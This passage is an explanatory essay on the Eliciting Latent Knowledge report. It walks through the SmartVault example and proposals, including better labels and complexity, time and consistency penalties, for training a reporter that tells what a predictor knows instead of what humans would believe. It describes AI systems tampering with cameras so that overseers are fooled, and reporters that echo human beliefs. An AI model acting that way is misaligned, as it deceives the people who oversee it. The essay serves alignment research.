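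This reply works better in Demski's probabilistic game than in the ELK report's version. An experiment might show that networks usually learn the concept of a diamond first, which would make the world the breaker describes less likely. But Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works however training shapes the model, so the builder would still lose unless the experiment made the bad outcome implausible. A method could therefore be refuted by their standard and still be very useful in practice. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and empirical research to go on in parallel.

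The ELK report's practical advice is also much less strict than its game. If Christiano and colleagues had a powerful AI and very little time to prepare, they would train a variety of reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as problematic if any reporter warned of tampering. They expect that a reporter that does well in training but fails later will usually fail by saying what a human would say. So if one reporter gives a frightening answer that a human would not have given, they would listen to it even if all the others disagree. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any reporter for giving frightening answers or for differing from the others.

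By the worst-case standard, a group of reporters is another strategy, and a single world in which they all miss the tampering would refute it. In practice, its value depends on how often they fail together. Demski makes the same point with the idea of a safety margin, which is the number of assumptions that can fail before a plan loses its last argument for safety. Suppose a plan rests on three assumptions and has three arguments for its safety, each using a different pair. If one assumption is false, one argument still stands, but none would if all three arguments relied on that assumption. Likewise, ten reporters that all behave like human simulators would give little more protection than one. A list of the worlds in which each strategy fails does not show how likely those failures are to coincide.

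## The first proposals: training on better-labelled data

A reporter learns from examples, so an obvious way to make it honest is to give it better ones. Christiano and colleagues try four strategies of this kind. In all four, people supply the answers the reporter has to match, and each strategy gives them more help than the last.

### Easy questions

The baseline strategy, from the simplest round of the game, is to train a reporter with labels only for situations that people understand. If a weak AI operates the SmartVault, anyone who watches the video and reads the list of actions can tell what happened. This AI might sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone would notice. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI is in charge. This could work because the predictor already represents what is going on, and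 putting that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to get the answers right.

A version of the earlier miniature net illustrates the breaker's reply. The predictor and the human both have nodes for actions, tampering, theft and screen. The human recognizes only crude tampering, such as a robot arm rewiring the camera in full view, and otherwise assumes the usual one-in-a-hundred chance of tampering. The predictor also represents a long, innocent-looking sequence of actions that always corrupts the camera, so that the screen shows a diamond whatever happens.

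If the SmartVault is considering that sequence, the direct translator arrives at its answer in three steps:

1. The predictor sets its action node to the sequence and infers the rest. Tampering is certain, the chance of theft is one half, and the screen will show a diamond.
2. The direct translator converts the values of the predictor's nodes into values for the human's nodes. In this tiny example each node has an exact counterpart, so it can simply copy them.
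3. Asked whether the diamond is gone, it reads the theft node and reports an even chance.

The human simulator uses much less of the predictor's work:

1. It takes only what a person would see, which is the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part with a diamond on the screen.
2. It enters these into the human's net and infers the other nodes as a person would. Since the actions look innocent, the chance of tampering comes out at about 2 per cent and the chance of theft at about 1 per cent.
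3. It reads the same theft node and reports that the diamond is almost certainly safe.

When the robot arm rewires the camera in full view, tampering is also certain in the person's net, so both reporters give an even chance of theft. Training contains only cases like this, so the labels can't distinguish the two reporters. If anything, the human simulator models the source of the labels more accurately, because a human produced them by watching videos.

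In realistic cases, the direct translator has to compute each human node from some of the predictor's nodes rather than copy it. Christiano and colleagues can't say precisely what functions it should use, or even why such functions should exist. Intuitively, they think both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. Direct translation would combine the two correspondences, going from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. They can leave this vague for now because a counterexample needs only one case where the right translation is clear.

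The human simulator needs a model of how people reason. A realistic predictor probably contains one already, since people will appear in the videos it predicts, and the reporter might reuse it. Christiano had this possibility in mind when he first wrote about the problem. The breaker in the ELK report instead assumes that the reporter learns its own model of people. This counterexample is simpler. It is also harder to get around, because stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's model wouldn't stop it from learning its own.

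The baseline strategy relied on the assumption that translating is the only way to get the easy answers right. The human simulator exposes this assumption, which Lakatos would call a hidden lemma.

### Asking the operator

The labels in the baseline strategy contain only what an observer could work out, so the builder looks for labels that contain more. A trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the result herself. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, gives the example of an operator who steals the diamond and tapes a photo of it to the camera lens. The observers think the diamond is safe, but the label says it is gone. A reporter that simulates the observers gets this case wrong, so training pushes it away from simulating them.

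Christiano and colleagues explain the operator's advantage using the example of a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities, any of which a person could think of if she looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around number 9. An observer who sees the video and the actions happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90. He finds that the operator hasn't used any of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. He could have followed the plan if she had explained it, but he didn't know to check number 9.

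The breaker therefore describes a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all one hundred vulnerabilities. The simulated observer finds number 9, so the reporter's answer matches the operator's label.

Perfect inference of this kind would take far too much computation in general. For example, an operator could encrypt some text, and an observer might need an exponentially long time to recover it. So the breaker settles for a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human's net. This reporter will sometimes miss what the operator did, but the breaker argues that this gives the direct translator no advantage. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look fine after an attack on vulnerability 9, it must have identified that vulnerability, and a reporter using a similar amount of computation can identify it too. If the predictor missed the attack, the direct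 translator will also give the wrong answer.

The two reporters give different answers once the SmartVault's AI finds an attack that no person could have thought of. The attack might corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, by exploiting a fact about transistors that depends on physics unknown to people. The direct translator would report the tampering, but even the best possible inference in the human's net would miss it, because that net doesn't include the relevant fact.

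A reporter trained on operators' labels to predict what an operator would say might still not reveal this attack. An operator who carried it out on purpose would know about it, but a human could only have hit on such a sequence of actions by accident, and would then be as surprised as everyone else. Christiano and colleagues admit that a lucky accident isn't the most likely explanation for such an unusual plan, but they think a reporter might plausibly generalize this way, since nothing in its training would have been so improbable. The most likely explanation could be even worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions.

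The strategy relied on the assumption that an operator's advantage over an observer resembles a powerful AI's advantage over people. But the operator and the observer understand the world in the same way, and the operator only knows better where to look, whereas the AI may understand the world differently. The builder's move is closest to lemma-incorporation, because the builder identified the step that had failed and added a fix for it to the strategy.

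### Teaching people more

If people lack knowledge that the predictor has, perhaps they can acquire it. Individuals learn about the world by reading, studying and considering arguments, and humanity learns by making observations and running experiments. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science". People doing science unaided might fall far behind a fast-learning AI, so the builder proposes that AI assistants help them.

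The assistants could themselves be dishonest, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants, and the developers train the next assistant to reproduce the result. Researchers hope to use both methods to break a task into smaller and smaller pieces, until a person can check the smallest directly.

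Nobody has shown that these methods will work for very capable systems, but the builder can assume that they do, and that the assistants explain everything as honestly and as well as they can. Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and thought the most severe ones would remain even under these assumptions.

With this help, an operator can devise attacks that depend on facts missing from the original human net. She might learn the physics behind the memory corruption, use it against the camera, and label the case correctly. A reporter that does its best inference in the original human net would mislabel this case, so the previous counterexample fails.

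The breaker answers that gradient descent may learn things with less computation than science can. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors. These adjustments don't correspond to the steps people take to understand something, so either process might need less computation for any particular piece of knowledge.

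AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a more powerful successor with a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They think it very plausible that the second system would cost much more to train. They can imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know only that these networks predict well.

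A solution to ELK must cost only slightly more than the unaligned benchmark. Suppose that training the predictor costs a million dollars, and that assistants able to teach people everything it has learned would cost a hundred million. The strategy would then fail even if the assistants worked perfectly. Within the budget, people can make only limited improvements to their Bayes net. The breaker's new reporter does its best inference in the best net they can reach, and its answers look right to the operator and all her assistants. If the SmartVault's AI then uses knowledge that is missing from that net, the reporter still answers that all is well.

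The AlphaFold comparison makes the breaker's world easy to imagine, but it doesn't measure how much work an explanation would take. Christiano and colleagues say the builder could still argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. The builder could keep asking the breaker whether people could have discovered some feature of the world by a particular method. If the breaker always says no, the builder could look for a contradiction among the answers, though Christiano and colleagues didn't see how to find one.

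The counterexample shows that the proposal assumes people with good assistants can keep up with gradient descent with similar resources. The proposal's claim is now limited to worlds where they can, so this round most resembles exception-barring.

### Adopting the best model

The builder's last idea in this sequence is to let people benefit from gradient descent as well. If it can find a better model of the world than science can, people could adopt that model and answer questions with it. The method is called imitative generalization, and it has three parts:

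- It considers a large space of changes that people could make to their picture of the world.
- It trains a model to imitate the predictions that a person with AI assistants would make after adopting any given change.
- It searches for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable to begin with.

The search looks for the change that makes the following sum as large as possible:

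log P(change) + Σ log P(observation | change)

The first term measures how plausible people find the change before seeing the data. The second adds up how well they would predict each observation if they took the change as given.

For example, suppose the SmartVault's camera freezes in 10 of 100 recordings. Just before each freeze, the system repeatedly accessed the same location in memory, which it did in none of the other 90 recordings. People believe the camera freezes at random about one time in ten. Another hypothesis is that the repeated access causes the freezing, and that predictions based on it are right 99 per cent of the time. People initially consider this hypothesis a million times less likely than random freezing, because they know of no reason why reading from memory should affect a camera.

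Under the random hypothesis, these 100 outcomes have a probability of 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Under the memory hypothesis, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is almost 50 trillion times higher and easily outweighs the initial doubt. The search would select the memory hypothesis for people to adopt, even if none of them would ever have thought of it. An operator could then use it to attack the camera and label the results.

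If this works, people get the best net that can be found with the resources needed to train the benchmark, which may be much better than the best net they could find by doing science. Their labels would then contradict the reporter from the previous round. The method is highly speculative, as Christiano and colleagues say. *notes on learning the prior*, an essay on an earlier form of the idea, presents it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment.

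The breaker grants that the method works and asks what the best net would look like. The memory hypothesis adds a fact about computers and leaves the concepts "camera" and "diamond" unchanged. The builder needs every change to be like this, because people have to use the new net to answer questions about diamonds. But the net that predicts best may have no node for a diamond, a robber or a room. It might also keep a node labelled "diamond" whose meaning has changed, which is just as bad and possibly worse, since people might not notice. They could use such a net to predict every pixel of the video and still not know how to label the case.

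The builder had assumed that the best model of the world would still contain the things people ask about. The round ends by naming the problem that arises if it doesn't, "ontology identification", and so it most resembles the Teacher's discovery of proof-generated concepts.

### Ontology identification

An ontology here is the set of things and concepts that a person or model uses to represent the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding how the concepts in a predictor's ontology correspond to human ones. Christiano and colleagues use the term for a special case of ELK in which the predictor makes inferences in some probabilistic model and the main challenge is to find that correspondence.

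They don't think an alien net makes the problem hopeless. People may be unable to discover such a net through science with a reasonable amount of effort, but once they have it, they can study how it works. Suppose aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns the result into a video of ourselves walking around. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules unaided, but with the code, we might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to people and tables. The right answer could be obvious once we found it.

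However, Christiano and colleagues want a procedure by which people could recognize the correct correspondence for any net the breaker might propose. People wouldn't have to carry it out during training, but it should be clear that they could if they had enough time. Without such a procedure, people still have a net that predicts very well and no way to tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

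In some cases it is fairly clear what a correct translation should do. An AI might represent the world as constantly changing fields, while people think in terms of solid objects that persist. If someone asks whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago, the answer should normally be yes, even if nothing in the AI's ontology has stayed the same. This is because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, that explanation is false, because the chair looks the same only because somebody picked a good match.

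A human concept can also be partly mistaken. Suppose that people think miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, while an AI's model contains viruses instead. If ten guests fall ill with the flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because viruses produce the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept a failure to give these answers as a convincing counterexample, because the idea of miasma is too vague for the right answer to be unambiguous.

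"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes several ways in which the AI's ontology might differ from ours. The standard example is a difference in physics, where people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids and the AI in terms of atoms, or where people use today's particle physics and the AI uses vibrating strings. This difference makes for simple examples but, according to the report, is not very likely. If it did happen, science might well keep pace with gradient descent, and the right translation might be relatively easy to pick out.

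An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do. It could make long-term forecasts from alien principles of sociology that don't involve what any individual wants or believes. Such an AI should predict quite well what individuals will say, so a reporter could easily learn to repeat what people would say instead of working out what the alien principles imply about those people.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy differences, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be recognizable as concepts at all. An AI might reason directly from a tangle of correlations, or mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world. In 2021, people who looked inside large language models found some structures they recognized and many they didn't. The models might have been thinking mostly in human concepts that nobody had located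 yet, or some of their thinking might have been quite alien. Christiano and colleagues considered both plausible and didn't think anyone knew enough to be confident.

Christiano and colleagues credit much of the idea to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization that had worked on the problem for years, and they considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification". The earliest discussion they know of, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, suggests matching each state in one model to a state in the other that behaves the same way. They think this proposal fails on a familiar counterexample, in which a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the sensors perfectly. The state in the human's model that behaves most like this one is the state in which the diamond is safe, so the method would match the two and report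 that nothing is wrong.

Solving ontology identification might still leave part of ELK unsolved. A predictor might also train smaller models of its own while making a prediction, or search for plans, and those processes could contain further hidden knowledge. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

The research also developed less neatly than the order of the rounds suggests. Christiano had started with a more worrying case, in which gradient descent produces a capable agent with its own aims. He turned to imitative generalization as a way to learn what such an agent knows without creating it, and ontology identification emerged as the most obvious obstacle.

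### A counterexample that changes

The picture frame, a counterexample in Lakatos's classroom, doesn't change when the pupils revise the theorem, so if a revision excludes it, the critics need a different solid. They come closest to adapting a counterexample in Gamma's second attack on the triangle lemma, where he keeps the cube but removes its triangles in a different order.

The breaker revises the bad reporter every time the builder revises the strategy. The reporter first simulates an ordinary observer, then one who checks everything a person could think of, and then one who has learned all the science that the budget allows. Christiano and colleagues still call it a human simulator for convenience.

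This is fair, because a bad reporter is something that training might produce, and a different strategy may produce a different one. But it raises the suspicion that the breaker can keep repairing the human simulator indefinitely. For strategies that only change the labels, there is a general reason to think so. Some process, however elaborate, generates the labels, and a reporter that predicts the output of that process will match them perfectly.

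Such a reporter is harmless only if the process gets the right answer whenever the predictor has the information to do so, because its answers would then be as good as the direct translator's. The last two strategies are meant to achieve this by giving people the predictor's knowledge. One fails because acquiring the knowledge may take too many resources, and the other because people may not be able to connect it to their questions. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data won't be enough and that training also needs a built-in preference for the direct translator.

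### Why the labels contain no mistakes

All of these arguments favor the builder by assuming that the people who label the data never make a mistake that a human simulator could copy. Suppose that in one of 10,000 cases the camera fooled everybody, so the label says the diamond is safe when it is gone. Only the human simulator matches that false label, so training that does nothing but minimize errors will select it over the direct translator. With perfect labels, the two would have tied. A random slip, such as pressing the wrong key, wouldn't have this effect, because a model of what people believe can't predict it any better than a direct translator can.

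Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a language model that learns from a long list of answers marked right or wrong. If the person marking them makes one mistake, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. The essay also claims that an AI trained on cases where people were fooled will definitely learn to convince people that the diamond is safe. This is too strong, because a single bad label does no harm if training favours the direct translator for some other reason, by enough to outweigh the error.

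Christiano and colleagues set mistakes aside partly for this reason. We can't tell how many errors are tolerable without knowing how strongly training favours the direct translator, but any real preference for it would make some errors tolerable. They also see many promising ways to reduce errors, whereas even perfect data would fit both reporters equally well. Yudkowsky considers mistakes more important. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he seems tentatively optimistic about handling them in current systems, but expects that for a sufficiently powerful AI the best way to predict the labels will always be to model the person who gave them.

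The simplest way to reduce errors is to penalize an answer only when people are confident that some alternative is clearly better. Training then rewards the reporter less for copying arbitrary human habits. But this rule can miss bad probability estimates. If the reporter gives the diamond a 10 per cent chance of being safe and it turns out to be safe, the answer wasn't clearly wrong, although 90 per cent would have been much better. Christiano and colleagues think drawing many samples from the predictor could address this.

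An AI critic could also point out ways in which a label might be wrong. It doesn't matter if this leaves people unsure about most cases, as long as they are still confident about enough of them. If a project needs a billion labels without a single error, checking all of them with extreme care might be too expensive. But if a few bad labels push training towards the human simulator, they should have an unusually large influence on the reporter, so researchers could search for such labels automatically and then recheck or discard them.

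Needing fewer labels would also help, since it is easier to label 10,000 examples correctly than a billion. However, the method for reducing the number of labels must not favour either of the two reporters. For example, letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor might speed up learning, but it could also give the reporter a ready-made model of human beliefs.

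## The next proposals: penalizing dishonest reporters

So far, training has scored a reporter only on its answers, which can't separate two reporters that answer every training question alike. Christiano and colleagues therefore turn from the answers to the way a reporter produces them. They look for a structural feature, such as length or running time, that counts against the human simulator more than the direct translator, and they add a penalty for it to the loss. Such a penalty is a regularizer:

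total loss = answer error + λ × penalty

λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight, which is 0.1 in the report's pseudocode. With perfect labels, both reporters have zero answer error, so training should select the one with the lower penalty, however small λ is.

The size of λ matters when some labels are false. Suppose that each answer that disagrees with its label adds 1 to the loss, and that one label in 10,000 is false in a way that only the human simulator reproduces. The direct translator then has an average loss of 0.0001 before the penalty. If λ is 0.1, its penalty has to be lower than the human simulator's by more than 0.001 to make up for this. With a larger λ, training could select the direct translator despite more false labels. But if λ is too large, training will select a reporter that always answers "yes", because it is very short and very fast.

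Researchers who inspect the predictor by hand still need a penalty. If one neuron represented whether the diamond is in the room, they could read it directly, though they would have to check that it doesn't instead represent whether a person *thinks* the diamond is there. In the hard cases, the translation is a complicated function of many neurons, and researchers need some rule for choosing between rival interpretations. Any rule they could state fully could also serve as a penalty in training.

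### Penalizing complexity

The builder first proposes to penalize complicated reporters. The pseudocode adds up the squares of the reporter's parameters, but Christiano and colleagues use this only as a stand-in for many methods that favour simple models. They expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially all of them.

The human simulator has to contain the human's entire Bayes net, including every concept and the relationships between them. The direct translator seems simpler because it only has to specify how each concept appears in the predictor's net. The builder can increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The direct translator then needs to define only a few concepts, while the human simulator still needs nearly the whole net to answer well. If people could trust this narrow reporter,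 they could train a general reporter to agree with it.

Christiano had compared the two lengths more formally in an earlier essay, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. He describes a person's model of the world by P, the probability of each possible history, and O, which says what someone would observe in each history. The AI has its own P′ and O′. A function c turns each of the AI's histories into a human one, and a function called Answer turns beliefs about human histories into words. For a question q and observations ω:

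direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(history | ω)))

human simulator: Answer(q, P(history | ω))

Both reporters need Answer, and the predictor already contains P′ and O′. So the direct translator has to specify c, while the human simulator has to specify P and O.

The breaker points out that the length of P and O depends only on how people think, whereas c may get longer as the predictor grows. For example, to answer how many people are in the room, c has to define a person in terms of rigid bodies if the predictor reasons about rigid bodies. If the predictor reasons about molecules, atoms or fields, the definition may get longer with each layer. Eventually c could be longer than P and O together, even for this one question. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* accordingly lists "arbitrarily severe" mismatches between the two nets among the features that make ELK particularly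 hard.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But the breaker only needs one plausible world in which c becomes longer than the human's model. They add that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough for translation to require a long program.

In the earlier essay, Christiano was less sure. He thought it very plausible that the human simulator is simpler but said his argument didn't feel solid. Anyone who knows the AI's model and c can derive most of the human's model from them, so specifying c might save as much complexity as it adds. On the other hand, people may arrive at their picture of the world roughly by searching for simple models that predict well. If so, a short program could specify that picture directly, without c.

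The builder might also try to make O longer by having AI helpers design increasingly ingenious sensors, all of which a human simulator would have to describe. Christiano suspected that a simple reporter could skip the details and calculate what the best sensors would reveal. In that case, the sensors would help only modestly unless they were impossible to fool. He also found it odd that people should have to build physical sensors to get information the predictor already has.

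The complexity penalty relies on the assumption that translating human concepts takes a shorter program than reproducing human reasoning. The breaker has described a world where this is false and the penalty favours the wrong reporter, so both the strategy and the argument for it fail by the worst-case standard. This problem would remain even if the labels had no predictable errors and the reporter had no model of people to reuse, the two difficulties that Christiano considers in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*.

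### Larger objects in the Game of Life

The Game of Life example makes the comparison more exact. People in that world see only the cell count of each block, and they explain the counts with a short list of objects. The list includes the 5-cell object that moves diagonally and a 13-cell object that moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2. Regions that people call "active" emit the smaller object on 2 per cent of steps and the larger one on 0.1 per cent.

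The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each type of object, while the human simulator stores the human's rules about size, movement and origin. For an object with 5 cells, the pattern is about as short as the rule. For an object with a million cells, the pattern would be enormous, but the rule would be almost unchanged, because only the number giving the object's size would get longer. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the direct translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells, and that the human simulator's length grows more slowly.

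Suppose the human's rules take 100,000 bits, there are ten types of object, and storing a pattern takes one bit per cell. With 100 cells per object, the direct translator needs 1,000 bits for its patterns. With 10,000 cells per object, the two reporters are equally long. With a million cells per object, the direct translator needs 10 million bits, while the human simulator still needs only a little over 100,000.

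The same is true of running time. To check whether an object is at some location, the direct translator compares every cell there with the stored pattern, so a million-cell object takes a million comparisons. The human simulator only checks which human histories fit the block counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that people whose familiar objects are larger also see the world in larger blocks. Without this assumption, a larger object would cover more blocks, and the human simulator would have more counts to fit.

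The growth in length also depends on the patterns having no short description. A huge object made of thousands of copies of one small part could take very few bits to store. A large predictor therefore doesn't by itself make translation complicated, but the strategy still fails because the breaker can choose irregular patterns.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which presents an earlier version of the example and was superseded by the ELK report, describes what could go wrong if training selected the human simulator. A person sees only cell counts, each covering 10⁷ × 10⁷ cells, and gets a new frame only every 10⁸ steps. The person distinguishes "still life", which stays the same, from "soup", which changes unpredictably. An adversary could turn a protective wall of still life into a kind of soup that keeps its cell counts constant, and sneak through it. The direct translator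 would call the wall soup, but the human simulator would still call it still life, so the person would believe that the wall was intact.

### Penalizing computation time

The builder's next idea is to penalize slow reporters. The human simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even one simple question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The pseudocode records the time before and after the reporter answers, and the penalty is the difference. In practice, one would calculate the time from the network's architecture and its input, because gradient descent can't use a clock reading.

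The human simulator again seems to have the advantage when the predictor is very large. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the direct translator has to read one in every thousand to find the diamond. That takes 10 billion operations. If inference in the human's net takes 1 billion, the human simulator is ten times faster.

But this calculation assumes that human inference takes a fixed amount of computation. Because of the operator's labels, the breaker has already had to replace the original human simulator with one that does the best inference it can, which may take much longer in difficult cases. The direct translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done in its own net, whereas the human simulator has to start again in a different net. The direct translator's advantage might grow with the predictor, and then a larger predictor would no longer help the breaker.

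The breaker replies that inference may not be very hard in the training cases. As in the operator's round, the human simulator only has to solve problems the predictor has solved, because the direct translator fails on the others too.

The hundred software vulnerabilities from the operator's round illustrate what the builder would need. An observer who checks them one at a time has at most a hundred possibilities to consider, but if the operator combines five of them, there are about 75 million. If the predictor identifies the right combination, the direct translator could read it from the predictor, while a human simulator that tried every combination would be extremely slow. But the predictor presumably found a quicker method than trying them all, and the human simulator may be able to use it too.

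So the builder needs training cases in which inference is hard for the human simulator, the direct translator can get the answer from the predictor with little computation, and no other shortcut saves the human simulator as much time. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to construct such a dataset, but they can't rule one out. They say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones.

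The counterexample therefore challenges the assumption that simulating a person is slow on the training data. It defeats a time penalty combined with ordinary data, but it doesn't show that the penalty would fail with a cleverly chosen dataset. For the broader strategy of combining a time penalty with any choice of data, it resembles one of Lakatos's local counterexamples, because it refutes a step in the argument but leaves the conclusion open.

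### Penalizing dependence on later results

The predictor computes the predicted video last. It must first compute what happened to the diamond, so a reporter that relies on the video is suspicious. The builder therefore lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's results to read, and penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is like attaching a question-answering branch to every layer of a network and preferring the earliest one that works.

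On its own, this penalty has a loophole. A reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which cost nothing to compute, and then repeat all of the predictor's work itself. So the builder also penalizes the reporter's own computation:

penalty = computation behind the results it reads + the reporter's own computation

The pseudocode combines the two parts. It gives the reporter the beginning of the video, the actions, and the random numbers that select one of the predictor's possible outcomes. It then measures how long the reporter takes. A reporter that uses a later result has to compute everything that leads up to it.

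Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Long afterwards, the screen rips and reveals the theft. Suppose he takes the diamond at minute 3 of the video and the screen rips at minute 9. The direct translator can report the theft after simulating three minutes, while the human simulator has to simulate nine to predict that people will notice. Both give the right answer, but the direct translator needs much less computation.

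The breaker's new reporter can answer before either event happens. If computing each additional node takes a lot of computation, it is worth searching at every stage for an argument that settles the answer, even if the search seldom succeeds. An honest reporter would answer "the diamond is safe" only once it had an argument that the diamond will be safe. The breaker's reporter gives this answer as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will believe it is. In training, what people believe is correct, so this extra rule never produces a wrong answer there, and training will favour it if it ever saves time.

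Suppose a very competent robber tampers with the camera at minute 2 so that it will show a diamond whatever happens. He will decide at minute 8 whether to steal the diamond, and will do it only if nobody can find out. At minute 2, it is uncertain whether he will take it, but already certain that people will never believe he did, so the breaker's reporter immediately answers that the diamond is safe. The SmartVault's own actions could tamper with the camera in the same way, and a search for plans that make this reporter answer that the diamond is safe might well find such actions.

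The penalty depends on the predictor being able to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out what people will believe. The breaker has described a case where the order is reversed and a specific reporter that exploits it. This refutes the penalty in its current form if the reporter's shortcut saves time on some of the training data. However, the reporter still has to recognize arguments that the diamond really is safe, so it must contain something like a direct translator.

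### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might determine whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. If someone rearranged the predictor's nodes, the answers would become gibberish. The human simulator only needs the nodes that represent the video, so it would work with many different predictors. The builder proposes a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with:

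penalty = log(number of predictors the reporter works well with)

A reporter "works well" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted videos. Nobody can count all such predictors, so Christiano and colleagues instead measure how hard it is to find one. Starting from the real predictor, gradient descent looks for the simplest alternative that still gives plausible answers when combined with the reporter. If the reporter and both predictors fit together perfectly, the penalty in their pseudocode comes to:

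complexity of the real predictor − complexity of the simplest alternative + complexity of the reporter

This formula rewards a reporter that helps to describe the predictor. Suppose the real predictor has a complexity of 1,000 units, the direct translator 300 and the human simulator 100. A penalty on the reporter's complexity alone would favour the human simulator. But the direct translator works only with predictors that have the right structure, and the simplest of these might have a complexity of 350 units. Its penalty is then 1,000 − 350 + 300 = 950. The human simulator might work with a predictor of only 100 units, which gives it a penalty of 1,000 − 100 + 100 = 1,000. The direct translator therefore has the lower penalty, even though it is three times as complex.

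The breaker responds with a human simulator that has memorized the real predictor. Before each answer, it checks one randomly chosen detail of the predictor in front of it, and it talks nonsense if the detail is wrong. This reporter works with exactly one predictor and takes hardly any extra time. Storing the predictor makes it more complex, but if the predictor is simple to describe, this costs very little. In a second world, where the real predictor has a complexity of only 50 units, the penalties are quite different:

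| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor has 1,000 units | Penalty if the predictor has 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 950 | at least 300 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | at most 150 |
| Human simulator that has memorized the predictor | 1,100 | 150 |

The simplest alternative can't be more complex than the real predictor, so a direct translator can save at most 50 units by helping to describe it, which is too little to offset the translator's own 300 units. Under this version of the penalty, the ordinary human simulator already wins without memorization. Memorization would matter if the penalty counted predictors and ignored the reporter's own complexity.

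A predictor can be simple to describe and still be very large. The Game of Life applies the same few rules to every cell of an enormous grid, and a model of physics could apply the same laws to every atom. Translation could therefore be slow, as the breaker needed in the earlier rounds, even though the predictor is easy to memorize.

The builder can object that a good predictor has to contain more than the laws of physics. It must also represent which arrangements of atoms are likely, including the ones that make up people, so it must contain a lot of human psychology. Christiano and colleagues answer that the human simulator describes how people think just as well as the direct translator does. Both reporters would therefore help equally with this part of the predictor, and the comparison would depend on the rest. They don't think the objection saves the strategy, but they say the question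 isn't completely settled.

The algorithm also has some practical weaknesses. If it checks only whether individual answers look plausible, the simplest alternative will be a predictor that rules out anything interesting ever happening. Such a predictor fits almost any reporter, so the direct translator would lose its advantage. Checking conditional probabilities might fix this, because that predictor would assign far too low a probability to almost every event. A reporter might also lower its penalty without becoming more honest by making an alternative too hard for gradient descent to find.

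The algorithm has the same structure as one Christiano proposed earlier. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with him on that proposal, describes many problems and ways to patch some of them.

The penalty depends on the predictor being complex enough for a direct translator to be worth its length. The breaker's predictor is too simple for that, so the strategy fails in the worst case unless the objection about human psychology is right. But Christiano and colleagues think reporters are typically much less complex than predictors, and they see significant promise in the method when that is true.

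### Penalizing inconsistent answers

The last proposal compares a reporter's answers across many cases, whereas these penalties consider one case at a time. Suppose two action sequences and their predicted videos are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably giving the answers people would have believed anyway.

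Christiano had described a similar idea in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. In his example, a hacked camera shows a cat in an empty room. If the hack has a visible flaw, both reporters say that the camera has been hacked. If someone removes the flaw, the direct translator's answer stays the same, but the human simulator switches to reporting a real cat. Christiano wanted to penalize jumps like this, but he found it very hard to define a small change in the AI's own model without relying on what a person would observe.

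An analogy from computer science suggests why comparing cases might help. A single powerful prover trying to convince a weak checker can work out the most convincing reply to each question. If the checker questions two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the other has been asked, so they have much more trouble maintaining a false story. This makes honesty the best strategy for many more problems. Similarly, a dishonest reporter that can't predict which other cases will appear beside the current one may have to prepare for an exponentially large number of them, so answering honestly might take less computation.

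### A suspicious correlation

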